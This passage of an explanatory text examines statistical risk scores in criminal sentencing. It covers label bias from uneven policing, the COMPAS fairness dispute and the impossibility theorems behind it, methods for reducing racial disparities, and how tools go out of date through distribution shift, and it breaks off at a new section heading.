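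Developers often defend an input on the ground that it makes the predictions more accurate. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that an input can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime worse. Suppose the developers add the district to the tool above. The scores now match the rearrest rates exactly:

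| | Risk score | Share who commit a new crime |
|---|---|---|
| Northside, earlier arrest | 36% | 60% |
| Northside, no earlier arrest | 19% | 31% |
| Southside, earlier arrest | 12% | 60% |
| Southside, no earlier arrest | 8% | 38% |

A Northside resident with no earlier arrest now scores higher than a Southside resident who has one, though the Southside resident is about twice as likely to commit a new crime. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.69 when measured against arrests, but falls from 0.58 to 0.54 when measured against crimes. People with no earlier arrest also offend less in Northside than in Southside, because heavy policing in Northside would have caught more of those who had offended before.

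The general rule is to drop an input if, among people with the same values on the other inputs, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. Developers can check the association with arrests but must assume the one with crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this rule on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county, using simulated future crimes. Adding the neighbourhood made the model better under some assumptions and worse under others. They also tested the rule in medicine, where the true outcome was available. A model trained to predict patients' costs was better at identifying the sickest patients when it left out past spending and demographic data, and it selected more Black patients.

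### Sentencing on poverty

Even an input that predicts crime may be unfit for sentencing. In the invented points table from earlier, having no job adds one point. Suppose Whitcomb had an accomplice in the burglary who was the same age and had the same record, but had lost his job. The two are equally to blame, but the accomplice scores a point higher, and near a cutoff that point could decide whether he goes to prison.

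In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, the legal scholar Sonja Starr argues that basing sentences on demographic and socioeconomic facts violates the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, and calls the practice discrimination "sanitized by scientific language". She also argues that a judge needs to know how a particular sentence would change the person's risk, which a score does not estimate. In *Sentencing, by the Numbers*, Starr (2014) reported that the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, had sharply criticised such sentencing in a letter to the federal sentencing commission.

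Defenders of the tools reply that judges already weigh such facts informally. A published table at least lets the defence see how much a job counts. Starr answers with a randomised experiment on fictional cases, which suggests that a risk score leads people to give risk more weight relative to the other purposes of a sentence, as well as replacing their own guess about the future. If judges do the same, a table would make unemployment matter more than before. The experiment cannot establish that judges respond this way, but it undermines the assumption that a formula only formalises what they already do.

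Even when a risk score leaves out poverty as an input, poverty may still affect the score through criminal history. But leaving it out does stop the state from adding prison time expressly because someone has no job.

### Tools that fit one group badly

Women commit new crimes less often than men with similar records. Suppose 800 men and 200 women all score six points, and 45% of the men and 25% of the women reoffend. In total, 360 men and 50 women reoffend, or 410 people in 1,000, so the manual lists the risk at six points as 41%. That figure is 16 percentage points too high for the women and 4 percentage points too low for the men. The error is larger for the women because men make up most of the sample, so the average is closer to the men's rate.

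Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) found this pattern in a tool for people under federal supervision after conviction. The tool left out sex and overestimated women's chance of rearrest. The arithmetic is the same at sentencing, where the error could keep a woman from being recommended for release. Developers can correct it by adding sex to the formula or by giving men and women separate risk figures. Either way, a man gets a higher figure than a woman with the same record. Starr argues that this is unconstitutional, and a defendant challenged it in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A state therefore has to choose between treating the sexes alike in the formula and giving women accurate figures.

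Researchers know the direction of the error linked to sex, but nobody had established it for Indigenous prisoners in the tools at issue in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, had spent more than 30 years in federal custody. He challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and no research confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

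Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. Seven of the nine judges held that the service had broken this duty. It had known of the concern for years and could have done the research, but kept using the tools without checking them. Two judges dissented on this point. They read "information" as facts such as age and criminal record, which meant the service only had to record test scores correctly.

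The Supreme Court of Canada rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, finding no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment for that reason. It declared that the service had failed in its duty, but it did not find that his scores were wrong. The majority also noted that a faulty tool might underestimate risk and endanger the public.

The case concerned prison decisions, such as security level and recommendations for parole, under a statute that governs the prison service and not sentencing judges, but the same statistical problem arises in court. If a group makes up 3% of a validation sample, a tool could be useless for that group and still have a respectable overall AUC. Checking whether the tool works for the group requires separate results from enough of its members.

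### Whether any prediction can escape the past

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that the racial disparity critics blame on the tools comes from prediction itself. She compares prediction to a mirror because it assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, any accurate forecast of arrests will show the same gap. Mayson therefore thinks that removing inputs or adjusting scores by race merely distorts the forecast. In her view, returning to unaided judgment would make predictions less precise, while judges would still rely on the same past.

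Mayson's argument holds in the Northside example for a judge who simply treats an earlier arrest as a bad sign. But a judge or developer who knew how heavily police patrolled Northside could take that into account. Mayson also argues that limiting a tool's inputs cannot remove a disparity without damaging the tool. That is true of a tool for predicting arrests, but dropping the district made the tool in the example better at predicting crime.

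Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reject the mirror comparison. Using causal methods on the COMPAS data, they found racial bias in the records and more of it in the output of common models trained on them. A model could add to a disparity through the way it assigns labels. Suppose a tool used only group reoffending rates, 55% for one group and 45% for another, and labelled everyone above 50% high risk. It would label everyone in the first group high risk and no one in the second, turning a gap of ten points into a gap of a hundred. Their evidence comes from one Florida county, where the scores were for use before trial, so it does not show that every sentencing tool amplifies bias, but it does show that an unequal past does not determine the size of the disparity in the scores.

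Starr's experiment raises a separate problem for Mayson's comparison of judges and machines. Even if their forecasts have the same racial gap, a printed score could make judges give the forecast more weight, and sentences would then differ more by race.

Mayson's proposals hold even if prediction is not an exact mirror of the past. She argues that the state should predict only the crimes that matter, and only where the data fairly represent who commits them. Where they do not, she says, a forecast cannot justify coercion, and the state should not predict "any arrest" instead because it is easier to count. Few tools would meet this standard, since even arrests for robbery and assault vary so much from city to city. Where the data are good enough, she wants the state to respond to high risk with support whenever possible. For someone like Whitcomb, a high score might then lead to drug treatment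 or help with housing instead of a longer sentence.

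## Why measures of fairness conflict

Even with perfect records, people would still disagree about whether a risk assessment tool is fair, because a tool can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. A dispute over COMPAS made this widely known in 2016. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants, and Northpointe, the company that sold it, denied this. Both sides used the same records and largely agreed on the figures.

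### The dispute over COMPAS

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two arrests for petty theft in Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and tried to ride off. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools worth $86. On a scale from 1 to 10, COMPAS gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

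ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. They dropped scores from parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial. They had two-year outcomes for 7,214 of these people. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The journalists counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk", and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

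| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| … of whom labelled higher risk (false positive rate) | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Rearrested | 1,901 | 966 |
| … of whom labelled low risk (false negative rate) | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Labelled higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| … of whom rearrested | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have the higher-risk label. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have the low-risk label.

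Broward County used these scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and none of them came from a sentencing hearing. Angwin and colleagues listed nine states that gave such scores to sentencing judges. Error rates might differ at sentencing, because the people courts convict differ as a group from the people police arrest. The conflict between the measures is arithmetic, so it applies at any stage.

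Northpointe replied in July 2016 that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. The company pointed to the comparison in the last row of the table. The higher-risk label proved right about equally often for both races, so COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended the tool on similar grounds. Using ProPublica's data, they compared rearrest rates within each risk category:

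| COMPAS category | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. Adding race to a person's score, age and sex did not significantly improve the prediction of rearrest. The researchers concluded that a given score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. In each risk category, police rearrested Black defendants slightly more often, so if rearrests were a fair record of crime, the scores slightly understated Black defendants' risk.

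Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people under supervision after conviction, and that ProPublica should not have grouped medium scores with high ones. When they counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. But the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from about two to nearly three, so the choice of cutoff does not explain the disparity. Flores and colleagues added that they were not endorsing the use of risk scores at sentencing.

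*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a reanalysis, found a mistake that affects both sides' figures. The journalists had applied the two-year cutoff wrongly, which left too many reoffenders in the data and raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The extra reoffenders barely changed the two error rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But they made the higher-risk label look more reliable than it was. With the same error rates and the corrected reoffending rate, the label would have been right about 52% of the time instead of 61%.

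### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica's finding follows from Northpointe's whenever the groups have different base rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In this group, pN people reoffend. The tool labels all of them high risk except the share it misses, which gives p(1 − FNR)N correct labels. Write PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. For every correct label there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

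FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. In both, 60% of people labelled high risk reoffend, and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders. Then:

- First group: (0.5/0.5) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 0.40
- Second group: (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 ≈ 0.17

Of 1,000 people in the first group, 500 reoffend and 500 do not. The tool labels 300 of those who reoffend as high risk, along with 200 of those who do not, a false positive rate of 40%. Of 1,000 people in the second group, 300 reoffend and 700 do not. The tool labels 180 of those who reoffend as high risk, along with 120 of those who do not, a false positive rate of about 17%. The rate is lower in the second group because fewer people are wrongly labeled high risk and more people do not reoffend.

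A developer who keeps predictive parity could equalise the false positive rates instead, but the false negative rates would then differ. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Any tool with predictive parity would therefore have had unequal error rates there, wherever the county set the cutoff between low and high risk.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about three conditions for numerical scores. The scores should be calibrated within each group. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in every group, and so should the average score of people who do not. No method can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

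A short calculation shows why. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who do not, and suppose that both are the same in every group. Then in each group:

p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

The right-hand side is the same for every group, so the base rates must be equal too. The only exception is when x = 1 and y = 0, which makes the fraction undefined. In that case, everyone who will reoffend gets a score of 100% and everyone else gets 0%.

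When base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions and still be useless. A developer could give everyone the same average score, from which a judge would learn nothing about the individual. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, and sentencing tools with AUCs around 0.7 are far from perfect. The theorem also covers estimates that people make, so a judge who relied on experience instead of a score would face the same conflict.

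### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Chouldechova worked out how unequal error rates could affect sentences. Suppose the guidelines for a crime allow 12 to 24 months, and a judge gives the minimum to everyone labelled low risk and the maximum to everyone else. With ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve 12 × (0.449 − 0.235) ≈ 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. Among those who would reoffend, the gap would be about 2.4 months.

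She also applied this rule to the Broward defendants, using sentencing ranges from Pennsylvania. Black defendants received longer average sentences for every grade of charge except the most serious, where there were too few cases to tell. No state sentences this mechanically, so the calculation shows what could happen if judges followed the labels closely. If a high score led to drug treatment instead of more prison time, a false positive would do less harm.

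*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that the two sides were answering different questions. Predictive parity helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, since it means that "high risk" is equally informative for each group. Fairness usually concerns what the judge then does. Hellman therefore looks at how a tool divides its mistakes between false positives and false negatives. In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. She sees this imbalance as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice, though not as unfair in itself.

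Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further, arguing that a perfectly fair predictor can have unequal error rates even when base rates are equal. Suppose ten people in one room hold coins that land heads 90% of the time and ten hold coins that land heads 10% of the time. In a second room, the figures are 60% and 40%. On average, half the tosses in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. A predictor uses only each coin's bias and predicts heads when heads is more likely. Of the ten tails expected in each room, it wrongly predicts heads for one in the first room and four in the second. The false positive rates are therefore 10% and 40%, although the predictor applies the same rule to everyone and nobody could do better. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates may be some evidence of unfairness, but of the eleven statistical criteria he considers,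 calibration is the only one he thinks fairness might require. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who study fairness in machine learning, argue that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is supposed to protect. Goel presented this work in a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. Error rates depend on who is in the group, as well as on how the tool treats them. Suppose the Broward police had arrested another 1,500 Black residents for trivial offences, all of whom scored low and did not reoffend. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 24%, almost the same as for white defendants. But nobody's score would have improved, and 1,500 more people would have had an arrest record. Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather treat people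 with similar risk alike.

The coin example may show little about real defendants. A reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that his reasoning does not apply to most automated decisions, and that equal error rates may be necessary for fairness in some of them. Hedden's predictor knows the exact chance of heads, but a sentencing tool has to estimate a defendant's risk from records that partly reflect policing. Unequal error rates could therefore come from the estimates rather than from real differences in risk.

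Calibration does not guarantee fairness either. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented people, half of group A reoffended. A tool that gave everyone in group A a risk of 50% would be calibrated, but it would overstate the risk of the 125 people whose risk was only 20%. If the state imprisoned everyone above 45%, all 125 would go to prison. A score can also mean the same thing for two races but not for the two sexes. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that a lack of calibration is unfair in itself, since people do not usually consider it unfair in other settings, such as hiring.

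Even if every measure has counterexamples, a state can treat a violation as evidence of unfairness but not as proof, as Fleisher proposes in *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. A large gap in error rates would then prompt an investigation into whether the base rates really differ and why. Researchers have also looked for weaker requirements that do not conflict. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, describe one that every calibrated score meets and that is compatible with equal error rates. But a score could meet it without being calibrated, so a judge could not take a "60%" estimate at face value.

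Mathematics cannot determine which measure of fairness to relax. Flores and colleagues quote the statisticians Imrey and Dawid, who wrote that whether to use these tools is a matter of "social policy, not statistical inference". Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, say the same about the relative weight given to false positives and false negatives. If policymakers do not set that weight, the algorithm's default applies. Legislatures have a strong claim to make these choices because they answer to voters and already set the limits on sentences. In practice, they often delegate such decisions, as Virginia's did to its sentencing commission.

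### Telling a real disparity from chance

A state that adopts any fairness measure needs to know whether a disparity is larger than chance would produce. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, proposes a test and tries it on four models that predict whether released prisoners will reoffend. The method divides the data into 250 parts, trains each model on 249 and tests it on the one left out, repeating this until every part has been left out once. This gives 250 estimates of each fairness measure for each race, and a standard significance test compares the averages across races.

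Which group the models disadvantaged depended on the measure. Among people who did not reoffend, all four models wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people, by 4 to 9 percentage points. But when a model predicted that someone would not reoffend, it was right more often for white people, by 1 to 5 points. By that measure the models disadvantaged white people, who had to pose a lower risk of reoffending to get a favourable prediction.

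The significance test probably finds too many violations, because it assumes that the results are independent, when any two of the 250 training sets are almost identical. In one comparison, Joshi counted a gap of 0.1 percentage points as significant. Flores and colleagues had warned in 2016 that trivial differences can become significant in large samples, and recommended looking at the size of a gap instead. Whatever the test shows, a court has reason to consider a gap of 9 points but not one of 0.1.

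### Ways to reduce disparities

Developers can reduce a disparity by changing the data, the way they train the model, or the cutoff. Changing the cutoff is the easiest to follow. Suppose a calibrated tool gives three possible scores to 1,000 people in each of two groups:

| Risk score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 400 | 200 |
| 50% | 300 | 200 |
| 20% | 300 | 600 |

If everyone with a score of 50% or more counts as high risk, the false positive rate is 53% in group A and 25% in group B. If the state raises the cutoff to 70% for group A only, that group's false positive rate falls to 24%, close to group B's. The change removes the high-risk label from 300 people, half of whom will reoffend. People with a 50% risk are then labelled high risk in group B but not in group A.

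According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Chouldechova did something similar with the Broward data, changing how COMPAS scores translate into labels so that the labels were wrong equally often for both races. The share of higher-risk labels that proved right stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. She had calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping that share at 59% for both races would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. Letting the share differ is therefore much less harmful. Broward County told ProPublica that it had not changed how it used the scores.

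Separate cutoffs for each race are legally risky in the United States, where courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to most government decisions that classify people by race. Many developers assume that the law also forbids using race inside the model, but Hellman argues that only some uses of race amount to treating people differently because of it. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants. A model could use race to count housing only for white defendants, which would make it more accurate and its errors less unequal. This is one scholar's reading of the law, and a state that relied on it would have to expect a legal challenge.

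Berk and Kuchibhotla used records of 300,000 people at arraignment, the hearing, well before sentencing, where a defendant first answers the charges. They trained their model on white defendants only, then applied it to everyone, so that its weights could not reflect how the system had treated Black defendants. Black defendants might still score higher because of longer arrest records, so they also reweighted the data to make the two groups' records comparable. The resulting forecasts showed no meaningful racial differences on standard measures of fairness.

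Berk and Kuchibhotla say that this method can help Black defendants without making any white defendant worse off. That may be true when the state can release as many people as it likes. Under a fixed quota, like the 25% target Virginia started with, recommending one more person for diversion means not recommending someone else. Berk and Kuchibhotla acknowledge that their forecasts might underestimate how often police will rearrest Black defendants, because the forecasts describe a fairer world than the one courts release people into. They also leave the legal questions open.

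Some corrections also make a tool harder to understand. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) notes that techniques for enforcing fairness generally transform the data or the scores in ways people cannot follow. They are therefore a poor match for interpretable models, in which a person can trace every step from inputs to score. Wang and colleagues built interpretable models for pretrial decisions in Kentucky and checked their fairness without applying any such correction. The models were roughly calibrated for Black and white defendants and for men and women, and ranked people about equally well in each group. A state can also search for a less discriminatory model among those that predict about equally well, as researchers have done in Catalonia.

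### What fairness costs in accuracy

Critics usually object that such corrections endanger the public. In the example with two cutoffs, 150 people who will reoffend lose their high-risk label. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that critics overstate this danger because they measure accuracy against rearrests. A model that predicts rearrest well may partly have learned whom the police arrest, so a correction that makes it worse at predicting rearrest might make it better at predicting crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai applied common fairness criteria to models trained on the COMPAS data and concluded that fairness did not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. They add that a fairer system could also be better at predicting violent crime.

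Their argument also affects how much weight to give the impossibility results. In the earlier example, people in Northside and Southside reoffended at the same rate, but police rearrested three times as many in Northside. An auditor using arrest records would find unequal base rates and conclude that the measures had to conflict. But the base rates of actual reoffending were equal, so the theorem would not rule out meeting all three conditions.

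Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, so neither they nor their critics can show whether the recorded gap in base rates is real. For robbery and assault, where Fogliato and colleagues found lower arrest rates for Black offenders, better records might widen the gap. A loss of accuracy in predicting rearrests is therefore a poor estimate of the harm to public safety, which could be larger, smaller or zero depending on the crime and the place.

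## How predictions go out of date

Every risk score is based on the records of people whose cases ended years before the defendant reached court. If those people or their circumstances differed from today's, a tool that passed its tests when it was new can give wrong scores now. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court warned that tools must be retested because of it.

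### Three kinds of change

Suppose a state built a tool that considers a single factor, whether the defendant has a job. In its data, 60% of the 500 people without a job reoffended, compared with 20% of the 500 with one. The tool uses these rates as its scores.

The mix of defendants could change. Say the state sets up a drug court, which takes half of the defendants with jobs out of ordinary sentencing. Judges now sentence 500 people without a job and 250 with one, and the overall reoffending rate rises from 40% to 47%, but both scores are still right. (This assumes that the drug court doesn't select people on something the tool leaves out. If it took the most motivated, those left behind would reoffend more often than their scores imply.)

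The base rate could change. Crime might fall across the state and cut everyone's odds of reoffending in the same proportion.

The link between a factor and reoffending could also change. For example, the state might start supporting convicted people while they look for work, so that being out of work is less strongly linked to reoffending than before. The table compares these last two cases, with numbers chosen so that overall reoffending falls to 25% in both.

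| | Original score | Actual rate after a general fall in crime | Actual rate after the support scheme | Score after adjusting the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No job | 60% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Job | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Everyone | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Adjusting the level means changing only the starting value, b₀, in the regression formula. Here staff would lower it by 0.81, which multiplies everyone's odds by 4/9. A 60% risk (odds of 1.5) becomes 40% (odds of 0.67), and a 20% risk (odds of 0.25) becomes 10% (odds of 0.11). This one change corrects both scores after a general fall in crime.

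Staff who looked only at the overall rate would make the same adjustment after the support scheme, and the average score would again be right. But the scores would be 10 points too high for people without a job and 10 points too low for people with one. Whitcomb's accomplice, who had lost his job, would score 40%, although the true figure for people like him was 30%. The tool would also be much worse at telling higher-risk people from lower-risk people. Its AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.57, compared with 0.70 after the general fall in crime. The state would need to estimate new weights from recent outcomes for enough people with and without each factor.

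Comparing today's defendants with the old sample is easy, but it detects only changes in the mix of defendants. When Virginia's staff compared their pilot sample with people convicted in 1995, nobody yet knew how many of the newer group would reoffend within three years, so they could not tell whether the base rate or the weights had changed.

### The Chicago cohorts

The most detailed study of this problem is *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023), which followed 1,057 children from Chicago whom researchers first visited at home in the mid-1990s. The older cohorts were born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger one in the mid-1990s. Illinois records showed whether police had arrested each person between the ages of 17 and 24.

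The researchers trained models on the older cohorts and then applied them to the younger one. The simpler model was a logistic regression on six classic risk factors: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. The fuller model used factors selected from a set of 35. In the older cohorts, both models' predictions closely matched the arrests. In the younger cohort, the simpler model overpredicted arrest by 89%, so where it gave a 50% chance of arrest, the actual rate was about 26%. The fuller model overpredicted arrest by 56%.

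The models' ranking also got worse, with AUC falling from 0.726 to 0.669 for the simpler model and from 0.730 to 0.712 for the fuller one. Some of that fall may be unrelated to time, because models usually do a little better on the people they were trained on. Stronger evidence comes from a second comparison, in which Montana and colleagues also trained models on the younger cohort and checked whether the old and new models put the same young people in the highest-risk quarter. Averaged over eight versions of the analysis, the overlap was only 53%, compared with the 25% expected from random selection. Overlaps were much higher, at 65% to 98%, between different types of model trained on the older cohorts and applied to those same cohorts.

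Adjusting the overall level of predicted risk would not have been enough. The regression's intercept fell sharply between the cohorts, from −0.77 to −1.70, but some of the weights also changed. Growing up with a single caregiver became a much stronger predictor of arrest. Having an immigrant caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older cohorts and a higher risk in the younger. The weights on sex and self-control hardly changed.

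Drug arrests, where police have the most discretion, did not explain the overprediction, because leaving them out gave nearly identical results. The overprediction appeared among Black, Latino and white participants and was smallest among Black participants, so it was a separate problem from racial bias. In an earlier analysis of the same data, changes in behaviour and changes in policing each accounted for about half of the difference between cohorts.

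The study did not select these people on the basis of a conviction, and most sentencing tools don't ask about a defendant's childhood. They also grew up during an exceptional fall in arrests. In Chicago, the major types of arrest fell by at least two-thirds. For these reasons, the 89% can't be used to estimate the error in a typical sentencing tool. Montana and colleagues came closer to the predictions a court would use when they added arrests at ages 17 and 18 as predictors and predicted arrests from ages 19 to 24. The simpler model still overpredicted by about 67% and the fuller one by about 35%.

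Persistent offenders may change less from one cohort to the next. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021), in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, grouped the same Chicago participants by their pattern of arrests over time. The share with occasional arrests was 21% in the older cohorts and 9% in the younger one, while the share with frequent arrests fell only from 4.9% to 3.7%. But arrest rates differed between cohorts even among the frequently arrested, so a tool for repeat offenders could also go out of date.

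### An old tool that held up

The results of a large British test are more reassuring. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS) predicts reoffending from age, gender and criminal history alone (Francis, Humphreys and colleagues, 2009, *OGRS 3*). Its third version, developed with data on people from the first three months of 2002, was still in use in England and Wales when Craik, Han and colleagues (2024) tested it for the Ministry of Justice in *Revalidation*. They tested it on 81,258 people who began a community sentence, a suspended sentence or supervised release from prison in the second half of 2018.

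Of these, 45.1% had a proven reoffence within two years. OGRS had predicted 48.9%, so after 16 years it was 3.8 points too high. Its C-index, a version of the AUC that allows for people who drop out of the follow-up, was 0.736. This test is more relevant to sentencing than the Chicago study, since everyone in it had a conviction and many had just received their sentence.

OGRS may have stayed accurate because it relies on criminal history, which also reduced the error in Chicago. Reoffending among convicted people in England may also have changed less than arrests among young people in Chicago. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

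The same tool did badly on people already partway through supervision, overpredicting reoffending by 17 points among those it rated high risk. OGRS calculates risk from the day a person enters the community and ignores how long they have since gone without reoffending. People partway through supervision therefore differ from those just entering the community in a way the tool's factors can't capture, which would have caused errors even in 2002. A judge may face a similar problem with a defendant who has spent a year on bail without a new arrest.

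### Changes in law and policy

A change in the law can immediately make a tool out of date. If a state raised the value at which theft becomes a felony, a tool that predicts new felony convictions, as Virginia's does, would overpredict them even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The error would be largest for petty thieves, so lowering everyone's score by the same amount would not fix it.

New offences can make a risk score less accurate, as happened with England's predictor of contact sexual offending. Its developers used data from the early 2000s, when "contact" meant physical contact. Parliament then created offences such as inciting a child to sexual activity and, in 2015, sexual communication with a child, many of which people commit online. Under official guidance, staff were to count most of these as contact offences when they calculated scores. In *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual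 Reoffending*, Emeagi, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) traced the predictor's loss of accuracy to this change. The tool predicted that 0.95% of offenders in the prison and probation system in June 2018 would commit a new contact offence within two years, but 1.37% did.

Multiplying every score by 1.4 would have corrected the total, but Emeagi and colleagues found that past offences of one type were often the best guide to future offences of the same type, so a record of online offending is a weaker guide to the risk of physical assault. They proposed two replacement predictors, one for direct contact only and one for indecent images together with indirect contact. The Ministry of Justice's *Actuarial prediction of sexual reoffending* (2024) came with an addendum on the policy changes the prison and probation service would make in response.

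Reforms meant to reduce reoffending cause a similar problem. *Danger Ahead* (2018), a law review article on bail by John Logan Koepke and David Robinson, describes "zombie predictions", which are based on data from before a reform and don't reflect its benefits. If a court starts sending text reminders and more defendants turn up, a tool built on earlier cases will overestimate how many will miss their hearings. Judges may then detain people whom the reform would have made safe to release. Similarly, if a state improved drug treatment for people on probation, a sentencing tool based on earlier probationers could overstate the risk of a community sentence.

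### Moving a tool to another place

When a tool moves to a new jurisdiction, the defendants, laws, police and records all change at once. Researchers built OxRec, a tool for predicting violent reoffending, using Swedish national registers. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested it against English police records and found that it systematically underestimated reoffending. After they updated the model with the English data, its predictions matched the outcomes well. They concluded that agencies may need to recalibrate a tool before using it. Their results concern people leaving prison, but a court that adopted a tool from elsewhere would have the same reason to check it first.

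A risk tool can mispredict arrests even in another city in the same state. Given the arrest rates that Fogliato and colleagues found in Tennessee, a tool built on simple assault arrests in Nashville would predict about twice as many arrests in Memphis as were recorded there, even if convicted people in both cities committed the same number of assaults.

### When scores change the data

Once judges act on scores, the scores affect the outcomes that developers will use to build the next version. Suppose judges begin to imprison everyone with a high score for two years. Of these people, 60% would have reoffended within three years if they had been left free. They now have only one year at liberty in that time, and 30% reoffend. A developer who counts three years from the date of sentence would conclude that they pose half the risk they do, and the new version might recommend releasing them.

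Laufer found signs in Philadelphia court records that incarceration itself raised the chance of later convictions, after allowing for the usual risk factors. If this is right, a high score that leads to a prison sentence helps cause the reoffending it predicted, and a validation study would count the prediction as correct. The evidence is suggestive at best, because judges may have imprisoned people for reasons that the court records don't show, and those people might have reoffended more often anyway.

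In tools that count earlier incarceration, such as Virginia's, a prison sentence also raises a person's risk score the next time they are sentenced. Laufer models how such effects build up with a version of Pólya's urn, a standard problem in probability. In its simplest form, the urn starts with one black ball and one white ball. Each time someone draws a ball at random, they put it back with another of the same colour. If black stands for prison, the chance of prison is 1/2 at the first hearing, 2/3 at the second for someone who went to prison the first time, and 3/4 at the third for someone who went both times. The chance of three prison sentences in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice what it would be if each hearing were a separate coin toss. Luck at the first hearing can therefore leave two people who start out identical with very different records. The urn is a simplified model, and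 nobody has measured how strong the effect is in actual sentencing.

A state could limit both problems by recording how each person's score affected the sentence. Developers could then at least separate people who were imprisoned because of their score from those the judge would have imprisoned anyway.

### Why updates come late

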